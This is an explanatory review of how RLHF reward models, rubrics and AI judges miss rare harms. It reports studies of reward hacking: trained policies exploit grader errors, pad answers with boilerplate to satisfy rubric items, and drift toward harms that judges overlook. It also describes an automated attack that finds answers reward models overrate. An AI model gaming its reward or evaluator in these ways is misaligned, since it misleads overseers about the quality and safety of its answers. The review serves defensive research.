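If the robot pushes a stone onto a red square and the stone sinks, its designers learn something that none of the comparisons showed, but they still have to add it to the reward. They can collect more judgments, write down criteria, or have a language model reason about each answer before scoring it. They can combine any of these with hindsight ratings, impact penalties or tail-risk constraints like those of Chittepu and colleagues.

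### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's answers cites a court case that does not exist, and the reward model scores these answers too high. A first round of 1,000 comparisons contains about two such answers. Training against the reward model then raises their share to 30%. If people now compare 1,000 pairs of the new policy's answers, about 420 pairs will include one answer that cites an invented case and one that doesn't. If people spot the invented cases, the reward model can be trained on hundreds of examples of a fault that appeared only about twice in the first round.

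The next round of training pushes the policy towards any answers the corrected reward model still overrates. These may be another kind that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the data, such as confident misreadings of real cases. New human comparisons of the policy's answers help correct the reward model, but its errors can return as soon as the policy produces answers unlike those people last judged.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured overoptimisation over four rounds of training. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers then fitted a much smaller reward model to the labels and trained the policy on it. The gap between the learned and true rewards narrowed with each round, but the gains flattened after three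 rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

Within each round, the gap between the two rewards was smallest while the policy's answers resembled those in the latest comparisons. It widened again as training continued, most rapidly in the first round.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest, probably because it gave the reward model more data. The best starting point for each round was the original model. Policies that carried on from the previous round could not recover from early overoptimisation, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A developer who finds a learned fault may therefore do better to retrain from an earlier version than to correct the faulty one, though the policies here had only 410 million parameters.

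Some methods shorten the interval between rounds by updating the reward model while the policy trains. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does this for a model that scores written critiques. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also gives rare outcomes more weight, so if the policy gets a prompt right 90% of the time, a wrong answer counts nine times as much as a right one. This weighting requires every answer to be labeled right or wrong, and most harms don't have such labels.

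People's standards can also change. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) calls retraining on new labels costly and slow, and proposes a reward model that takes a few recent judgments as input along with the answer and adjusts its score to them.

Collecting labels repeatedly still misses any harm that labelers overlook. Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not test this because their simulated labeler defined the true reward.

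### Choosing which pairs to label

Labels are expensive, especially when only a doctor can give them, so *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses an algorithm to choose which pairs to label. The IMPEC experiments gave this idea some support in simulated tasks, but results with language models are less encouraging.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing prompts and answer pairs at random with a method that picks the prompts on which the policy's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. The tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The selection method gave no consistent advantage and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. Oh and colleagues think these models learned so much in their original training that training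 on a random sample of their answers works almost as well.

Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness was a useful exception. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and the model's average accuracy on general tests fell by 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge. Its accuracy hardly changed when it was trained with selected pairs.

These results are average win rates, which a rare harm would barely affect. The selection method also skips prompts whose answers vary little, so it would miss a prompt that the policy answers in nearly the same dangerous way every time.

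Choosing which pairs to label can even introduce errors when a language model supplies the labels, as *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) explains. Suppose a judge is too lenient on medical answers and too strict on legal ones. In a random sample, the effects of these two errors on a shared feature, such as caution, may cancel out. If the algorithm selects mostly medical pairs, the strictness no longer offsets the leniency, and the reward model learns to be too lenient.

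### Attacks on the reward model

Developers can also search for answers that a reward model overrates and add them to its training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this search. They trained an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low:

attack reward = r₁ − λr₂, provided that r₁ is above the target's average for that prompt

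Here r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the second model's score, and λ is larger than 1. The researchers kept the answers to which the two models gave unusually different scores. They paired each with an ordinary answer, labelled the ordinary one as better without asking anyone, and added about 1,000 of these pairs to the reward model's training data.

The attack exposed faults in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed that the attack answer was worse in 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on the target. After two rounds of repairs, the attack stopped working, and policies could train on the repaired reward model for two to three times as many steps before they stopped improving. The process took about three times as much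 compute as ordinary training.

Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the attack kept finding similar answers. The repairs also did little to improve harm detection, as the repaired model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions was 85.1%, compared with 85.4% for a conventional one. The search finds answers that one reward model overrates and the other doesn't. If both score a fluent answer with a dangerous dose highly, that answer gets no attack reward, and no human sees it.

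People who attack a model by hand can bring knowledge that neither reward model has, but only about harms they think of.

### From constitutions to rubrics

A written criterion can cover a harm before any example of it exists. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a language model uses a short list of general principles to compare answers, and its choices replace human comparisons for harmlessness. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) split safety into small rules, and a language model grades each answer against them. Constitutions are still used as rewards, as in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores answers against one during training.

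Since 2025, many researchers have written a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. A language model decides whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here s is 1 if the answer meets an item and 0 if not, and w is the item's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a reward from a program that checks the answer is a rubric with a single item. Rubrics extend this kind of reward to medical advice, research reports and other tasks where no program can check the whole answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers also use programs to check closed problems alongside rubrics to score open questions, and this combination has outperformed either method alone.

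### An answer that passes every item

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a ten-month-old baby's cough, and a doctor writes this rubric, with a weight of 1 for each item:

1. Explains that a virus causes most coughs at this age.
2. Says that most coughs clear up by themselves.
3. Recommends frequent feeds.
4. Suggests saline drops for a blocked nose.
5. Suggests keeping the baby away from smoke.
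6. Explains that antibiotics don't help against viruses.
7. Advises against over-the-counter cough medicine.
8. Names fast or laboured breathing as an emergency.
9. Names fewer wet nappies as a sign of dehydration.
10. Says when to call a doctor.

One answer does all of this and adds that a spoonful of honey at bedtime soothes a cough. That is reasonable advice for a five-year-old, but honey can give a baby under one botulism, a dangerous form of poisoning. This answer scores 10/10. Another answer leaves out the honey but doesn't mention smoke, so it scores 9/10, and training favours the answer that recommends honey.

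The doctor can add an item with a negative weight for recommending honey. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a version of the formula in which penalties reduce the top of the fraction but not the bottom. With a weight of −0.5, the dangerous answer still scores higher, 0.95 to 0.90, because its ten good points make up for the penalty. With a weight of −5, its score falls to 0.50. But an answer that suggests propping the baby up on a pillow at night, which could cause suffocation, still gets full marks.

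A general item such as "contains nothing dangerous for a baby" would cover honey, pillows and much else. If it has a weight of 1, both answers meet ten of eleven items and tie. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes grouping items so that an answer gets credit only if it meets all of them, which would stop easy items from making up for a failure on the safety item. The general item, though, depends on the grader to identify honey as dangerous for babies without being told.

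### Rubric scores and overall quality

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) separated errors in grading from omissions in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts, each with its own rubric, and then graded it with three of the strongest language models available. When the training grader was weak, the trained model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. Of the rubric items it had just begun to get credit for, the share that all three strong models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

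The most common mistake was to give full credit when only half of an item was met. For example, if an item required both a warning and the reason for it, the grader accepted the warning alone. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

Better grading did not solve the second problem. When the three strong models compared the final policy with the starting model using the rubrics, they preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They rated the two on a scale from 1 to 7:

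| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. About 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. During training, the policy satisfied more items of the first kind (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the second (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and they trained each policy only once.

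Safety items can make the problem worse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a policy can satisfy an item such as "advises the user to consult a doctor" by adding a standard sentence to every answer. The honey answer could pass the tenth item this way.

Language models grade single rubric items about as well as people do. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three strong models' verdicts with those of human experts in medicine and science. The models' macro-F1 scores, which give "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, were 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100. Human graders agree with one another to a similar degree. This supports using language models to apply a rubric, but it does not show that the rubric is complete. In the cough example, experts and models could agree on every item and still give the honey answer full marks.

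### Repairs to rubrics

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of rubric items at each training step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes it harder for the policy to specialise in what the grader rewards, but the method adds no new items to the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair defects in the rubric before training starts.

*MetaRubric* (2026) comes closest to repeated data collection. It revises the rubric's items during training in response to the policy's errors, while keeping what the original rubric was meant to require. If the policy starts recommending honey and a person or model identifies this as an error, the next version of the rubric can penalise it.

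### Reward models that reason before scoring

A reasoning reward model writes an assessment, which may include its own criteria, before it scores an answer or picks the better of two. For the baby's cough, it might write that the child is ten months old, that honey is unsafe before age one, and that this danger outweighs the good advice. No labeler or rubric has to mention honey, because the language model's original training text includes this fact.

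The model has to retrieve the fact, connect it to the baby's age, and weigh it heavily enough in the verdict. Training doesn't necessarily teach this, because the usual method rewards only a correct final choice. An assessment that picks the right answer for being shorter gets the same reward as one that explains the danger.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, give more detailed feedback. They first train three specialist reward models, for maths, code and safety. A single student model then writes assessments of its own, and the specialist for that subject indicates at each word whether it would have been more or less likely to write it. The table compares the student with a model trained on the same mixture of data in the usual way, on chat and writing tasks outside the three subjects:

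| Test | Usual training | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 58.1% | 61.0% |
| Creative writing, best of several answers | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Professional content, best of several answers | 46.0% | 52.7% |
| Creative writing, two answers | 67.7% | 65.0% |

The student did better on three of the four tests and worse on one. All four measure the quality of chat and writing, so they give little evidence about harm.

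Another of Su and colleagues' experiments is more informative about harm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the usual way, added one subject at a time, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training data | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Maths | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Maths and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Maths, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

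Training the model to judge maths also improved its judgment of code, but its judgment of safety got worse until it trained on safety comparisons. On the safety questions of *RewardBench 2*, where guessing gets 25%, the reasoning model scored 32.7% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size, scored 69.8%. Neither had yet been trained as a reward model. The two models differ in more than their ability to reason, but the result shows that long reasoning alone doesn't make a model good at recognising harm.

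The student also improved in all three subjects, most of all in safety, when Su and colleagues gave the specialists a short written description of what to check. The safety description covered both helping with harm and refusing harmless requests. So this reasoning model benefited from human judgments about safety and from explicit instructions, even though its original training text presumably described many of the same harms.

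### Evidence that a judge can see

Even a well-informed judge can't assess a harm without access to the evidence. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested this on agents that use computers. In their hypothetical example, an agent sends a slide deck to an email group as requested. The record of its actions looks routine, but the group includes an address outside the company.

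One judge received the record of the agent's actions, and another received tools to inspect the files and accounts the agent left behind. Both used the same language model and the same definition of harm. Of 127 confirmed harms, the first judge caught 60% and the second 78%. At least one judge caught 86%, and both missed the other 18 harms.

A single judge that could both read the record and inspect the results did worse than the pair of separate judges, apparently because it checked less. On one set of tasks, it made about half as many tool calls as the judge that could only inspect the results. Inspecting the results also produced more false alarms, with 14 on 86 harmless runs compared with 6 for the judge that read the record. Setia and colleagues tested finished agents and did not use the judges as a training reward. They suggest turning newly discovered harms into fixed checks, which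 take fewer resources to run repeatedly.

### Whether general knowledge fills the gaps

Some of this evidence supports the view that language models now contain enough information about human values to fill most of the gaps that labelers leave. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the strong models had no list of what had gone wrong, but when they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they rated the trained policy as less accurate and less relevant. The thousands of specific items in the rubrics had not detected this decline.

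*Jev-as-a-Reward* used the probability of harm from a commercial judge called Jev as a reward in training, instead of fitting its own reward model, and added a score for helpfulness on harmless prompts. The share of harmful requests that succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. A general question about harm, with a few examples, was enough for a large improvement.

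But the same study suggests that a second judge often shares the first one's errors. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Two other safety models missed 15 and 16 of those 30, when each would have missed about three if its errors were independent of Jev's. In a separate audit of answers from late in training, people found ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. Stronger language models, including some of the most advanced, caught at most one of the ten. Ten cases are few, though, and people can disagree about borderline answers.

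Bukharin and colleagues found a similar overlap. When they attacked a reward model built on Llama, human annotators judged the attack answers worse in 83% of pairs. Another Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, judged them worse in only 24%, and DeepSeek-R1, which is from a different family, in 71%.

Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, harm judges from two model families agreed with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the result doesn't depend on which model the researchers picked. But the models would also agree if both had learned from text that recommends honey for coughs without mentioning age.

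A policy could also learn to exploit errors that judges have in common. To detect this, *Jev-as-a-Reward* measures both the percentage of harmful answers that the judge passes and their number. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful before training, and the judge passes 10 of them. After training, 20 of 1,000 are harmful, and the judge passes 6. The percentage has risen from 10% to 30% because training removed a larger proportion of the harms the judge caught than of those it missed. But the number has fallen from 10 to 6, so users are safer. If the number had risen to 15, the policy would have shifted towards harms that the judge misses.

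By the main measure, the amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and in seven of them the fall was too large to attribute to chance. When the researchers converted the probability to a pass or fail, the amount rose in both runs, probably because an answer with a 49% probability of harm then earned the same reward as one with 1%, so the reward did not push the policy further below the cutoff. How developers convert a judgment into a reward can therefore matter as much as the judgment itself.

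Like the earlier HarmBench comparisons, these experiments mostly concern harmful requests. On ordinary prompts, the reward in *Jev-as-a-Reward* measures whether the policy refuses and, in some versions, how helpful it is. A parent's question about a cough would count as ordinary, so the judge would not score whether the answer was harmful. There is fairly good evidence that general knowledge covers well-known harms when somebody requests them, but much weaker evidence that it covers harmful details in answers to innocent questions.

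### An experiment to separate the two views

Researchers could test this by choosing harms in advance and keeping them secret from everyone who builds the reward. Some should be well documented, such as feeding honey to babies. Others should have been discovered only after the judge's original training, such as a new drug interaction. The prompts would be innocent questions whose answers could include these harms.

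They would then train copies of one model on the same prompts with three different rewards:

- a conventional reward model fitted to comparisons that contain none of the chosen harms;
- a reasoning judge with a general instruction to consider harm;
- the same reasoning judge with an added list that names the chosen harms.

At several points in training, experts would count the harmful answers without knowing which reward was used to train the policy that wrote each one. If the chosen harm appears in 1% of answers from one policy and 2% from another, the experts would need to read about 2,300 answers from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

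If general knowledge fills the gap, the second policy should cause about as few of the harms as the third, and clearly fewer than the first. If the judge has a blind spot and the policy exploits it, the number of harms the experts count for the second policy should rise during training while the judge's count stays flat or falls. Repeating the test with a judge from another model family would show whether both judges share that blind spot.

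A reasoning judge may do better on well-documented harms than on new ones. It could handle the honey case well and still approve the new drug combination, because its training data didn't cover that combination. Developers could then leave the well-documented harms to the judge and concentrate human effort on quickly adding new accident reports and medical findings to its instructions.
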